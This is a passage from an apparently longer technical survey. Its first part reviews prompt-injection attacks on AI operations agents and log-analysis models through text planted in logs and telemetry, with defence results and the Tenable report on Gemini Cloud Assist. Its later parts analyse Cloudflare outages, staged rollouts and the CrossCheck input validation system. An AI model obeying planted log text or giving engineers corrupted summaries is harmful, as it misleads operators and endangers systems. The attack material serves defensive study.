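Pasquini and colleagues built a defence called AIOpsShield, which removes everything users supplied from the telemetry before the agent reads it, without trying to judge which text is malicious. It can do this because software usually writes log entries from templates, which are fixed sentences with blanks for details such as a time or a name.

Before the agent is deployed, AIOpsShield sends requests containing a harmless marker through every entry point it can find in the application. It then searches the telemetry for the marker to find the places where an outsider could write text. For free-text entries, a language model produces a template that recognises the entry and isolates the part the user supplied. Software tests each template, and Pasquini and colleagues recommend that an engineer check it too. The social network needed 84 templates, the hotel service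 12 and the shop 132.

Suppose the application then records that the user anna_k is not registered. The agent receives the entry with a label such as User#12 in place of the name, while engineers keep the original log. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still notice that one name has failed 500 times or that two programs have rejected the same name.

None of the attacks succeeded when the researchers repeated them with AIOpsShield in place. To measure its effect on normal work, they gave the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 twelve tasks involving real faults, three times each, with no attacker. The agent completed 18 of the 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it.

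That small difference is only limited evidence that the defence does little harm. The agent failed five of the twelve tasks every time with or without the defence, including all three that asked it to analyse the fault, so the defence could not have lowered its score on those five. The faults were wrong port settings and missing database accounts, which an engineer can find without knowing what users typed. If an application crashed only on names with an apostrophe, replacing the name with the label User#12 would hide the clue.

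AIOpsShield can miss a field that the setup requests never reached, or an entry with no regular structure. An application update that adds new error messages would probably require repeating the setup. The researchers tested the defence by repeating their original attacks and did not write new ones to get around it. They argue that defenders have the advantage in finding every field because, unlike most attackers, they can read the application's source code.

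It does not cover other sources of text. An attacker who has tampered with one of the agent's tools can send text through that tool. A support ticket consists almost entirely of what a user wrote, so replacing that text would leave the agent with almost nothing to read. The attacker can also still cause real errors, much as a group of phones can create real traffic, and the agent might respond with a needless change.

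### Checking the action instead of the text

Another approach lets the agent read anything but restricts what it can do. Shayoni and colleagues compared several defences of both kinds. A dash in the table means they did not test that defence on approved changes.

| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Warning in the model's instructions | 25.6% | 100% |
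| The same warning, repeated after the text | 21.7% | – |
| Markers around the untrusted text | 18.3% | – |
| Second call to the model to judge the action | 10.0% | – |
| Ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 0% |
| Check against a trusted approval record | 0% | 100% |

A defence that stops nine attacks in ten may only delay an attacker who keeps trying. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each would succeed at least once 65% of the time.

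The approval check is an ordinary program that permits a configuration change only if a separate change-management system lists that exact change, for that device, as approved and due at that time. Otherwise the agent takes a safe action such as fetching logs. The result of 0 in 240 follows almost directly from the design, because none of the attacks had an entry in the change-management system and the researchers assumed that the attacker could not create one. The experiment does show that the check, unlike the complete ban, need not block legitimate work.

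The check also rules out repairs nobody has approved yet, which removes much of the speed that makes an agent attractive in an outage. It can't help if an engineer finds the agent's proposal reasonable and approves it.

### Models that only advise

Some language models have no tools and only help security staff read logs. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested one small model, GPT-4o mini, in that role. The attacker wants the model to overlook a break-in. The server logs requests that try to break into it, and such a request can also carry text meant for the model.

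The researchers generated artificial log entries, including 120 in each test that recorded attacks. The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Planted text succeeded if the model called the recorded attack harmless, left it out of the summary or played it down, or recommended doing nothing. The table covers the two kinds of planted text that worked best. One falsely claims to come from someone in authority, and the other imitates the layout of a finished analysis.

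| Task and planted text | No defence | Model told that log fields are untrusted | The same, with a keyword filter | The same, with a fixed choice of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Summary, imitated layout | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, imitated layout | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

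Summaries were the easiest output to corrupt. The model rarely called an attack harmless outright, so software that checked only for that verdict would have missed nearly all of the corrupted summaries. When text with false authority targeted labels or recommendations, a warning about untrusted fields worked better alone than combined with a filter or a fixed set of answers. When it targeted summaries, adding either one to the warning reduced the attack's success.

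Averaged over all tasks and kinds of text, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with a fixed choice of answers. These averages understate the danger because they include two kinds of text that almost never worked. One was the direct order to ignore instructions, which also failed in the AIOpsLab trials.

AIOpsShield would be harder to use in security work. It relies on users' text being of little value for finding a fault, but an attacker's text is often the evidence. If a label replaced a suspicious request, the model could not determine what the sender had tried to do.

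The weakness has also appeared in a commercial product. In *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), the security company Tenable describes how text in a log could influence Google's cloud assistant when a customer asked it about the logs. The assistant could then show the customer a convincing link to a fraudulent site. Tenable reported the problem in December 2024, and by March 2025 Google had fixed it by making links in log summaries unclickable. Tenable describes no case of the flaw being used against a real customer. The fix removed the easiest way to exploit a misleading summary, but it would not stop a summary from being wrong.

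### Whether an engineer would notice

Pasquini and colleagues chose remedies that resemble ordinary repairs so that an engineer who reviews them might approve them. They did not test this on engineers, but they found that the agents made the false explanation more convincing by adding true details. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and cited it as the cause of the errors, though the planted text had not mentioned the version.

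Experiments on other tasks suggest that many reviewers would miss the problem. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly manipulated. With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% later reported noticing anything odd or being unsure. In the task most like an operations agent proposing a harmful remedy, the agent recommended a malicious software package. None of the IT professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of other participants. The groups were too small to show that professionals do worse, but the results showed no advantage from their experience.

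A warning that interrupted the work raised the share of participants who noticed to 25%. But that warning appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so an operator would need a detector to know when to show it. The participants were also paid volunteers in a 40-minute study, with no system of their own at risk.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found better results among 36 programmers who knew that a coding agent's work might contain mistakes. The study involved no attacker. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 programs that had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%. Programmers were often confident when they missed the defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of those tasks.

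They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Part of the difference is repair time, but careful checking also takes time, and an engineer has little of it during an outage.

The text the engineer sees probably matters as much. There is no reason for a real error message to contain repair instructions, as Pasquini and colleagues point out, so the planted entry looks strange to anyone who reads it. But the agent's report may include only the conclusion. In Google's assistant, customers had to open an extra panel to find the planted text. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that software track where each piece of text came from and require the model to cite the fields behind any verdict that an event is harmless. If agents also had to cite the fields behind the remedies they propose, an engineer could see that the only evidence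 for a downgrade was text an anonymous visitor had typed into a login form.

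## The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

On 18 November 2025, a faulty data file for a machine-learning model stopped much of Cloudflare's network from delivering web pages for about three hours. Cloudflare's servers sit between visitors and its customers' websites, where they store copies of pages and filter out unwanted traffic. No attacker was involved, but the failure affected real users, whereas the attacks in the earlier experiments reached only emulated networks, recorded data or test services. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the Cisco-owned network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services that had problems. Cloudflare's own account, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), calls it the company's worst outage since 2019.

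### The file behind the bot score

Each request to a Cloudflare customer's website goes through a program called the core proxy, which applies the customer's security settings. One module of the proxy, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to give each request a score that estimates whether a person or an automated program sent it. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, a score of 1 means that the request was almost certainly automated, 2 to 29 that it was probably automated, and 30 to 99 that it probably came from a person. Customers can write rules such as "block every request that scores below 30".

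The model uses features, which are individual traits of a request, such as the technical details a browser sends with it. These are listed in a feature file. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network at once so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

The query listed the columns of a certain table, and each column became a feature. Cloudflare's database spreads its data over many machines. One set of tables, called "default", gives a combined view of the data on all the machines, and another, called "r0", holds the underlying data. The query didn't specify which set to use. That had never mattered, because the account that ran the query could list only the columns in "default".

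At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers began letting accounts list the columns in "r0" too. The change was part of an effort to stop one user's bad query from affecting everyone else's. The feature query now returned columns from both sets, which filled the file with duplicates.

### Sixty features and a limit of 200

To save time while handling requests, the bot module reserves memory in advance for at most 200 features. The model was using about 60. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the new version of the proxy detected the problem, but its programmers had not written code to handle it. They had used a function that stops the program if there is an error. Visitors whose requests needed the bot module received an error page.

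Prince doesn't explain how about 60 features became more than 200. He says the file doubled in size and the number of rows in the database's response more than doubled, but the feature count would have had to more than triple to exceed the limit of 200. The file may have listed features that the model wasn't using, though Prince doesn't mention any. ThousandEyes repeats the figures without explaining the increase.

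### Why service failed and recovered in turn

Engineers were gradually introducing the new permissions across the database cluster. Every five minutes, the query ran on one part of the cluster. If that part had the new permissions, the whole network received a bad file. Otherwise, the network received a good file and recovered.

Suppose a quarter of the cluster had the new permissions and each query ran on a part chosen at random. About one file in four would be bad, so the network would work roughly three-quarters of the time. With 12 files an hour, the chance of at least one failure each hour would be 1 − 0.75¹², or 97%. As the update spread, bad files became more common, until every file was bad and the failure was continuous.

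Cloudflare changed the database gradually, which would normally have limited the harm. It didn't here because a file from a single updated machine went to every Cloudflare server. The gradual change also made the cause harder to find, because the error cleared up by itself and then returned, which internal errors don't usually do.

Cloudflare staff suspected an attack. The company's status page, which runs entirely on other companies' equipment, failed during the outage, so it looked as if someone was attacking both the page and Cloudflare's network. In the internal chat, engineers worried about Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices behind a recent series of very large attacks. The status page's failure turned out to be a coincidence.

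### Three hours to the main repair

The times below come from Prince.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors on customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem |
| 11:35 | Engineers open an incident call |
| 13:05 | A workaround reduces the harm to two dependent services |
| 13:37 | Engineers, now confident that the bot file is the trigger, concentrate on restoring an old one |
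| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files and finish testing the old one |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network and most services recover |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

Cloudflare has published different figures for the length of the outage. The main failure lasted just over three hours, whether it started at 11:20, as in Prince's text, or at 11:28, as in the timeline. A repair plan that Cloudflare published in December 2025 gives the length as about two hours and ten minutes. That figure may leave out the periods when service had recovered, but the plan doesn't explain it.

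The automated test detected the problem in three minutes, but engineers took about two hours to trace it to the file. They first noticed slow responses from Workers KV, a data store that many other Cloudflare products use, and began by trying to reduce the traffic to it. Cloudflare's own security systems also blocked some staff from using tools they needed, because those tools depended on services that had failed.

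Most customers who weren't already logged in to Cloudflare's control panel couldn't change their settings. The login page uses Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that checks whether a visitor is human, and Turnstile had stopped loading. Many people also couldn't log in to their employers' internal applications through another product, Access. Pages that did load were slow because software that collects details about errors was using a lot of processing power. After the main repair, so many customers tried to log in at once that the control panel slowed down again until about 15:30.

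From about 11:48, when Cloudflare confirmed the problem publicly, ThousandEyes saw some Cloudflare customers change their internet address records so that visitors went straight to the customers' own servers. X did so at around 13:40 and became reachable again, though more slowly for people far from its data centres. The network delay rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds from Tokyo, but only from 4.1 to 8.3 milliseconds from Seattle. These organisations lost Cloudflare's bot filtering until they switched back, which some did a day or more later.

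### The old proxy scored everyone zero

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the core proxy to a new one. The bad file made the new version return errors, while the old version kept running but could no longer produce bot scores and gave every request a score of zero.

A score of zero means that Bot Management did not evaluate the request. Because zero is less than 30, a rule that blocked every score below 30 blocked everyone, including people the model would normally have recognised as human. A rule that blocked only scores from 1 to 29 would have let everyone in, including bots. Customers had therefore decided what would happen when no score was available, probably without realising it. Customers whose rules didn't use the score noticed nothing.

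The old proxy's failure was probably harder to notice. Error pages show up at once in a count of server errors, but a visitor blocked by a bot rule looks like a blocked bot in the site owner's records. Prince acknowledges that these customers would have had many false positives but doesn't estimate how many visitors they lost.

As part of a workaround at 13:05, Cloudflare moved Workers KV and Access back to an earlier version of its proxy. That version had the same fault, but it did less harm to services that didn't need a bot score, and errors fell.

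### The model's weights were not at fault

The model's learned weights were sound, and the fault was in the data that Cloudflare's systems supplied to it, although Cloudflare later described the cause as a failed rollout of its machine-learning classifier. On the new proxy, the module crashed before the model could score anything. On the old one, the zero was a placeholder that the model had not computed.

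Testing the model's accuracy would therefore not have prevented the outage, but a much simpler check on the file would have, such as rejecting any list in which a feature appears twice. Cloudflare hadn't applied such checks because its own systems wrote the file. One of the first repairs Prince promised was to check these files as strictly as user input, which would also help against deliberate tampering.

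The model contributed indirectly. It depended on fresh data, so Cloudflare updated the file every five minutes and sent it across the whole network within seconds. If the file had been a list of fixed rules that an engineer updated once a month, the same database error would have had far fewer chances to reach the network.

### Keeping the old file, or letting traffic through

Cloudflare announced on 1 May 2026 that it had finished the repairs. If a server now receives a bot file that it can't read, it keeps using the last configuration that worked, an approach Cloudflare calls "fail stale". In November, this would have left the model with a feature list a few minutes or hours out of date. The model might have missed some new bots, but people could still have opened web pages.

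A server without an old file, for example one that has just restarted, must either fail open, letting traffic through without the check, or fail closed, blocking it. The bot module now fails open. Cloudflare's December plan identified two places where failing open would have prevented most of the harm. The code that reads the file could have used safe default values, and the proxy could have passed requests along when the bot module crashed.

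Failing open is the wrong choice for some services. If Access let people through whenever it couldn't check their identity, a fault could open a company's internal applications to anyone. In November it failed closed, and nobody whose login failed reached the application behind it. Cloudflare says it has reviewed each case by asking whether reduced service is better than none. Failing open is risky even for a bot filter, because an attacker who can make the filter fail can then send any number of bots through it. Keeping the old file avoids this risk, which is a good reason to try it first.

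Neither measure helps if the software accepts the bad file. Software can easily reject a file with too many features, but a file with 60 features, one of which is wrong, would load normally and might lower the scores of real visitors. An operator would have to discover the error from its effect on traffic.

To address some of the causes of the slow response, Cloudflare also created backup ways for staff to reach 18 essential services, and more than 200 people practised using them in April 2026. The company banned the programming shortcut behind the crash, except in tests and build scripts, and uses AI code review to enforce the ban.

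### Releasing a change to a few users first

Before the outage, Cloudflare already released new software in stages, a process that Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues describe in *Scaling with safety*. New software goes first to Cloudflare's employees, then to some free customers, and then to larger groups. Engineers choose measurements of a service's health, such as the share of requests that end in a server error over ten minutes, and set a limit, such as 0.1%. The release system checks these measurements where the new code is running. It then continues the release, pauses for further checks or restores the previous version, without waiting for an engineer.

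The system has to take its measurements from the servers that run the new version. Suppose those servers handle 0.05% of traffic and every request there fails. Their error rate is 100%, but the rate for the whole network rises by only 0.05 percentage points, which is under the limit. The system also has to measure more than errors. The old proxy's zeros caused no server errors, so a system that counted only errors would have let the bad file spread. Measuring the share of requests with a score of zero would have revealed the problem immediately.

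Configuration files skipped these stages and travelled by a faster system that reached 90% of servers within seconds. On 5 December 2025, before Cloudflare had changed this, a change sent through the same system caused another outage. Engineers were increasing how much of each request the firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly discovered security hole (Cloudflare, 2025). They released that increase gradually, but an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they switched the tool off through the fast system. This exposed an old bug, which this time made only the old proxy fail. For about 25 minutes, errors affected customers who account for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare carries.

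One of the repairs Cloudflare finished in 2026 is Snapstone, a system that releases configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically if measurements worsen. Cloudflare says the November file would now affect at most a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the fault. It says "most" internal configuration changes now go out this way, so some may still reach the whole network at once.

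### How much a staged release saves

The harm from a bad release depends on how many people it reaches and for how long. If N people are using the network at any moment, and a share fᵢ of them are on the bad version for tᵢ minutes during stage i, then

user-minutes lost = N × (f₁t₁ + f₂t₂ + …).

Suppose N is 10 million and everyone on the bad version loses service. Monitoring detects the fault after 5 minutes, and automatic rollback takes 1 minute more. Without automatic rollback, engineers need three hours. A staged release goes to 1% of users for 10 minutes, then to 10% for 10 minutes, then to everyone. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe Cloudflare's network.

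| Release | Users on the bad version | User-minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, engineers repair it | 100% for 180 minutes | 1,800 million |
| All at once, automatic rollback | 100% for 6 minutes | 60 million |
| Staged, automatic rollback | 1% for 6 minutes | 0.6 million |
| Staged, but monitoring takes 25 minutes to detect the fault | 1% for 10 minutes, 10% for 10 minutes, 100% for 6 minutes | 71 million |

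Automatic rollback reduces the loss by a factor of 30, and starting with 1% of users reduces it by another factor of 100. As the last row shows, a staged release can still deliver the bad version to everyone if each stage is shorter than the time needed to detect the fault. Keeping the first stage at 1% for 30 minutes would reduce the loss in that row from 71 million user-minutes to 2.6 million.

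The December outage allows a similar estimate with real times. Errors on 28% of traffic for 25 minutes are equivalent to a total outage of 7 minutes. Automated alerts came about three minutes after the change, and reversing it took about one minute. If Cloudflare had first sent the change to a representative 1% of servers and reversed it automatically at the first alert, the loss would have been equivalent to a total outage of less than a second.

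That estimate assumes that the first stage is representative. The December bug affected only customers who were on the old proxy and used a particular set of firewall rules. A first stage made up of employees or free customers with different settings might have shown no errors, and the release would have continued.

A staged release also takes time, which is a problem for a file that changes every five minutes. If each version spends 30 minutes in testing, six versions are in progress at once, unless the operator produces fewer. Cloudflare reports that one of its other systems started more than 50 staged releases in a week, often with several overlapping. At its old pace, the bot file would need 2,016 a week. During each test, attackers could use methods that the newest version would have caught. A half-hour delay seems minor compared with three hours of error pages, but it would affect every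 update, and serious faults are rare.

In *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, Pope announced in August 2026 that Cloudflare's bot model now retrains continuously on live traffic, where earlier versions had stayed fixed for months or longer. Bad weights, including weights that attackers have influenced through the traffic they send, could now reach the network as well as bad data files. Each new version first runs in shadow mode, without affecting visitors. Cloudflare compares its results with the current model's and doesn't release it if it would score real people worse. This comparison tests for the kind of harm that the old proxy caused in November 2025, which an error count would miss. The test depends on knowing which visitors are real people, which Cloudflare has to estimate from evidence such as how often visitors pass a challenge.

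### An outage caused by automating a risky task

One of the repairs caused another outage on 20 February 2026, while the work was still under way. No machine-learning model was involved. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how a new program removed the internet routes for about 1,100 blocks of customers' addresses, so people couldn't reach services at those addresses.

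Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces to other networks that it can deliver traffic for them. When a customer wanted to stop, staff removed the blocks by hand. Cloudflare considered this risky and wrote a program to do it. The program was supposed to query the address database for blocks awaiting deletion. Its query included the right filter, "pending_delete", but with no value, so the database software treated it as a request for every block, and the program began deleting them all.

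The programmer had included a limit in the query, but the two pieces of software interpreted it differently. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, at first took this for the common mistake of forgetting the limit. Hochstein argues more broadly that Cloudflare was trying to make a dangerous manual task safer and ran into an undiscovered bug in the automation. Engineers had tested the steps a customer would take, but not a program making changes on its own, and their test data was not realistic enough to expose the problem.

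The program worked through the list gradually, which limited the damage by giving an engineer time to intervene, although nobody had designed it as a staged release. It withdrew about a quarter of the 4,306 blocks, or about 22 a minute, in the 50 minutes before the engineer stopped it. At that rate, withdrawing all of them would have taken more than three hours.

Stopping the program did not restore the addresses. Cloudflare restored about 800 blocks around 20:20, an hour and a half later. The other 300 took until 23:03 because the program had also deleted the settings that connect those addresses to Cloudflare's products. Tuber and Trumic say the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline, from 17:56 to 23:03, is an hour shorter.

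Roughly 85% of the lost service came during the slow recovery, after engineers had found and stopped the cause. If the program withdrew blocks at a steady rate, customers lost about 27,500 block-minutes of service while it was running and about 150,000 more after it stopped. The second figure would be somewhat lower allowing for customers who restored their own addresses early.

Cloudflare had no last known good configuration that it could quickly restore. The same database recorded customers' choices and controlled the live network, so deleting an entry removed both the route and the record needed to rebuild it. Tuber and Trumic planned to separate the two by saving regular snapshots of the settings and releasing each snapshot in stages. They also planned an automatic cut-off for changes that withdraw too many routes too quickly. The cut-off would work regardless of the cause, so it could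 stop a faulty cleanup program or a model that had made the same mistake.

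## Traffic engineering in wide-area networks with wrong inputs or learned routing

Cloudflare's bot model failed because other software gave it a bad file. Bad input also causes many failures in wide-area networks (WANs), which carry traffic between data centres in different cities and countries. In *CrossCheck*, Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied engineers' reports on every major outage on one large cloud company's WAN from 2019 to 2024. The most common root cause, found in more than a third of the outages, was wrong input to the SDN controller, the central program that computes routes.

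Krentsel and colleagues don't name the operator, but most of them work at Google, and they cite a Google Cloud incident report from February 2023 for one of the outages. Engineers at other cloud companies told them informally that wrong inputs cause outages there too. An older study of more than 100 outages at Google did not find wrong inputs to be the leading cause. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that operators may have since fixed the problems that were most common then.

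### What the controller receives

The controller needs a demand matrix and a topology to choose paths with enough capacity for the traffic. Each entry Dᵢⱼ of the matrix is the rate of traffic entering the network at router i and leaving at router j. The topology lists the working links and their capacities. Servers at the network's edge often measure the demand, while the topology combines engineers' records with routers' reports. Dozens of programs collect and merge these data, and an error in any of them can reach the controller.

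In one outage, a new version of the measuring software added up the servers' demand incorrectly, so the controller received only part of the total, and severe congestion followed. In another case, a bug made routers send some messages twice, and one copy wrongly indicated that no packets had arrived. The control software treated the affected connections as broken and removed them from the topology.

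### A third of the capacity missing

The outage that Krentsel and colleagues describe most fully began with an update to some of the regional programs that read link data from routers. Each program combined its routers' replies into a map of its region. The update had a timing bug, so an updated program could finish its map before every router had replied. Another program joined the regional maps, and the combined map was missing about a third of the network's available capacity.

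The controller fitted as much traffic as it could into the capacity shown on the map, and the excess led to throttling (deliberately slowing the senders) and congestion. The controller would have rejected an empty map or one with an empty region, but every region on this map had some capacity. Updating only some of the regional programs didn't contain the fault, because the controller used the programs' combined output for the whole network. Cloudflare's gradual database change had failed to limit the damage for the same reason.

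A small example shows how a correct solver can cause this. Suppose three 100-gigabit-per-second links connect two cities, and 240 gigabits per second of traffic has to cross. The third link is longer, so the controller uses it only when necessary.

| Controller's input | Controller's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 on each link | All 240 arrive |
| Third link missing from the topology | 100 on each of two links | 40 throttled while the third link is idle |
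| Demand reported as 120 | Half of the traffic on each of two links | 120 sent to each link, so 40 is lost |

In the second row, the decision is optimal for a network with two links, so an engineer testing the solver would find nothing wrong with it.

Krentsel and colleagues do not attribute any of these outages to a machine-learning model, but the finding matters for learned routing because a neural network that replaced the solver would depend on the same demand and topology data. It might also perform worse when that data is wrong. A solver at least finds good routes for the network described in its input, while a model trained on complete maps may behave unpredictably when a third of the capacity is missing from the map.

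### Checking the input against the counters

Operators already check inputs with fixed rules, often written after a particular outage. One rule required every metropolitan area to have at least one router on the map. It didn't prevent an outage in which a bug removed many, but not all, routers from many areas. A stricter rule might have caught that error, but it might also reject a correct map after a disaster that disabled many routers.

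CrossCheck, the system that Krentsel and colleagues built, instead compares the input with what routers currently measure. It relies on flow conservation, which means that traffic doesn't appear or disappear along the way. For a link from router X to router Y:

- the bytes that X sends should equal the bytes that Y receives;
- the total traffic into each router should equal the total out of it;
- the load that the demand matrix implies for the link should equal the load that the counters measure.

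CrossCheck works out the implied load by reading the routers' forwarding tables, following each demand along its path and adding up the demands that cross each link. In the third row of the example, a reported demand of 120 implies a load of 60 on each of two links. The counters would show both links full.

These equalities are only approximate, because some packets are in transit or lost and routes change during the measurement. Krentsel and colleagues measured the differences on the production network over two weeks.

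| Comparison | Typical agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the two ends of a link agree that it is working | 99.98% of reports |
| Traffic sent and received on a link | Within 4% on 95% of links |
| Traffic into and out of a router | Within 0.21% at 95% of routers |
| Load implied by demand and load measured | Within 5.6% on 75% of links, and within 15.3% on 95% |

To check the topology, CrossCheck takes a majority vote of five signals for each link. Two are the physical state of the connection at each end, and two are whether each end still receives the other's regular test messages. The fifth is whether the link carries traffic. In the second row of the example, the controller had left the missing link idle, but the other four signals would still show that it was working.

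### When the counters are wrong too

Router counters can also fail, so CrossCheck tries to correct their readings before it checks the input. Suppose a bug makes the counters at both ends of the link from router X to router Y read zero. X receives 200 units of traffic and sends 120 through its other links, so the link to Y must carry the remaining 80. The same calculation at Y gives 80, and so does the demand matrix. CrossCheck then has three estimates of 80 and two of zero, so it uses the majority value of 80.

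The calculations at X and Y depend on neighbouring links, whose counters may also be wrong. CrossCheck therefore repeats them 20 times, each time choosing at random which estimate to use for each neighbouring link, and gives more weight to results that come up often. It then fixes the value for the link with the strongest agreement, uses that value to reconsider the other links, and repeats this until every link has a value. Krentsel and colleagues proved that this repairs any false counters on a single link if all the other counters, the demand and the routes are correct.

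CrossCheck gives the demand matrix a vote, even though it is testing that matrix, to prevent faulty counters from making a correct matrix look wrong. In a simulation of the European research network GÉANT with 30% of counters faulty, CrossCheck raised a false alarm in more than 90% of checks without repair and in under 2% with the full repair. Most of the improvement came from the matrix's vote.

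After the repair, CrossCheck counts the links on which the implied and repaired loads agree. A faulty router usually causes disagreement only on the links around it, while a wrong demand matrix causes it along every affected path. On the production network, CrossCheck treated loads within 5.588% of each other as agreeing, and flagged the demand matrix if the loads agreed on 71.4% of links or fewer. It set both thresholds from two weeks of data that the operator believed to be sound.

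### Why a 1% false-alarm rate is too high

A controller may recompute routes every few minutes, and each new input needs a check. One check every five minutes adds up to 288 a day, or 105,120 a year. The table shows how many false alarms would result if every input were correct.

| False-alarm rate per check | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1,051 a year, or about three a day |
| 0.1% | 105 a year |
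| 0.01% | 11 a year |
| 0.0001% | One in about ten years |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, engineers would investigate about 80 false alarms every four weeks. If one input were actually wrong during that time, they might well dismiss the genuine alarm along with the others. Automatically rejecting each suspect input would spare engineers these investigations, but the controller would then needlessly use old data about three times a day.

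Larger networks make it easier to keep the rate low, because the share of links that agree varies less by chance. Let p be the probability that a link agrees when the demand matrix is correct, n the number of links and Γ the share that must agree. If links agree or disagree independently, Krentsel and colleagues show that

false-alarm rate ≤ exp(−n × [Γ ln(Γ/p) + (1 − Γ) ln((1 − Γ)/(1 − p))]).

With p = 0.75 and Γ = 0.6, the limit is about 5% for 54 links, 0.2% for 116 and nearly zero for 1,000. But at the production network's stricter threshold of 71.4%, the limit for 1,000 links is about 3.5%, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a usable rate there. Links are also not fully independent, because one route change can disturb every link along a path. An operator therefore has to measure the rate on its own network.

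### Four weeks beside a live network

Krentsel and colleagues ran CrossCheck for four weeks on live data from the production network, as a shadow system whose verdicts did not affect routing. It raised no false alarms and detected the only wrong input known to have occurred.

That input came from a software update that counted every server's demand twice. The existing checks missed the error, which lasted for most of three days before someone noticed it. It did not disrupt users' traffic because it affected a separate copy of the database, which some capacity-planning systems used but the live controller did not. Krentsel and colleagues also ran CrossCheck on data from an earlier outage, in which a false report had caused a router's healthy links to be taken out of service. CrossCheck identified the links as healthy.

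Four weeks is a short test for a system that should go years between false alarms. If CrossCheck ran every five minutes, it made 8,064 checks. Even if these were independent, having no false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of about one in 2,700 checks, or one every nine days. One detected error is also too few to estimate how many others CrossCheck would miss.

The researchers first had to adjust the system to the network. Only some routers counted packet headers, which made the measured loads about 2% higher than expected from the demand data. Some traffic also left a data centre and returned to it without crossing the WAN, so it appeared in the counters but not in the demand matrix. Another operator would probably find different discrepancies in its network.

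### Simulated faults, but no attackers

To test more kinds of error, the researchers used recorded demands and routes from the same network, along with public data from GÉANT and Abilene, a small research network in the United States. They simulated the counter readings and added noise similar to that on the real network.

On the production network, CrossCheck detected 74% of the errors that removed 2% to 3% of total demand, and every error of 5% or more. Detection was only slightly worse when the errors raised some demands and lowered others, leaving the total about the same. Detection was harder on Abilene because it has only 12 routers, so an increase in one demand often cancels a decrease in another on the same link.

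CrossCheck also tolerated many faulty counters. It raised false alarms only after more than 30% of counters read zero, or about 25% when whole routers failed together. It was more sensitive to missing forwarding tables, and raised false alarms once more than 4% of routers failed to report theirs. These results may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers began by drawing the noise on each link independently, while real disturbances can affect many links at once.

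They tested only faults, not an attacker who chooses false values to avoid detection. Their paper contains an example of what such an attacker could exploit. Routers A and B each send 100 units of traffic to the same middle router, which has separate links towards D and E.

| | True demand | False demand |
|---|---|---|
| A to D | 100 | 0 |
| A to E | 0 | 100 |
| B to D | 0 | 100 |
| B to E | 100 | 0 |
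| Load on each link from A and from B | 100 | 100 |
| Load on each link to D and to E | 100 | 100 |

Both matrices imply the same load on every link, so the counters can't distinguish between them. Al-Eryani's theorem on undetectable measurement attacks describes the same kind of limit. A random bug is unlikely to produce such an exact swap, but an attacker who could edit the demand matrix might choose it. The controller would then plan for two flows that don't exist and ignore the two that do. If it moved one of the false flows to a new route, the counters there would no longer match the predicted load, but CrossCheck could detect this only after the bad routes were in use.

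CrossCheck is separate from the rest of the control software, which helps against some attacks as well as bugs. It collects router data in its own database, so someone who altered the software that builds the topology would not automatically control the check. Its main logic is only about 350 lines of Python. A check takes about ten seconds and can run while the controller computes routes, so it need not delay them.

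### How DOTE turns past demand into routes

CrossCheck would not detect a controller that receives correct inputs but chooses bad routes. This can happen when a neural network chooses the routes, because it is trained on only some of the possible demands.

A conventional system often forecasts demand and then finds the best routes for the forecast. *DOTE* (Perry, Frujeri and colleagues, 2023) proposed a neural network that skips the forecast. It takes recent demand matrices, for example from the past hour, and outputs how to split the traffic between each pair of routers among the available paths. A common aim is to minimise the maximum link utilisation, the highest ratio of load to capacity on any link.

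*A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (2023), which presents the same system, explains that the system skips the forecast because forecasting methods usually aim to minimise the error in predicted demand, and the forecast with the smallest error doesn't always lead to the best routes.

Suppose a flow of 100 can use two links, each with a capacity of 100. Another flow, which also uses the second link, is 90 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise. Past traffic doesn't help predict which value comes next, so the forecast with the smallest average squared error is the mean, 60.

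| Method | Share of the first flow on the first link | Busiest link when the other flow is 0 | Busiest link when it is 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the best routes for a forecast of 60 | 80% | 80% full | 110%, so traffic is lost |
| Minimise average utilisation of the busiest link | 95% | 95% full | 95% full |

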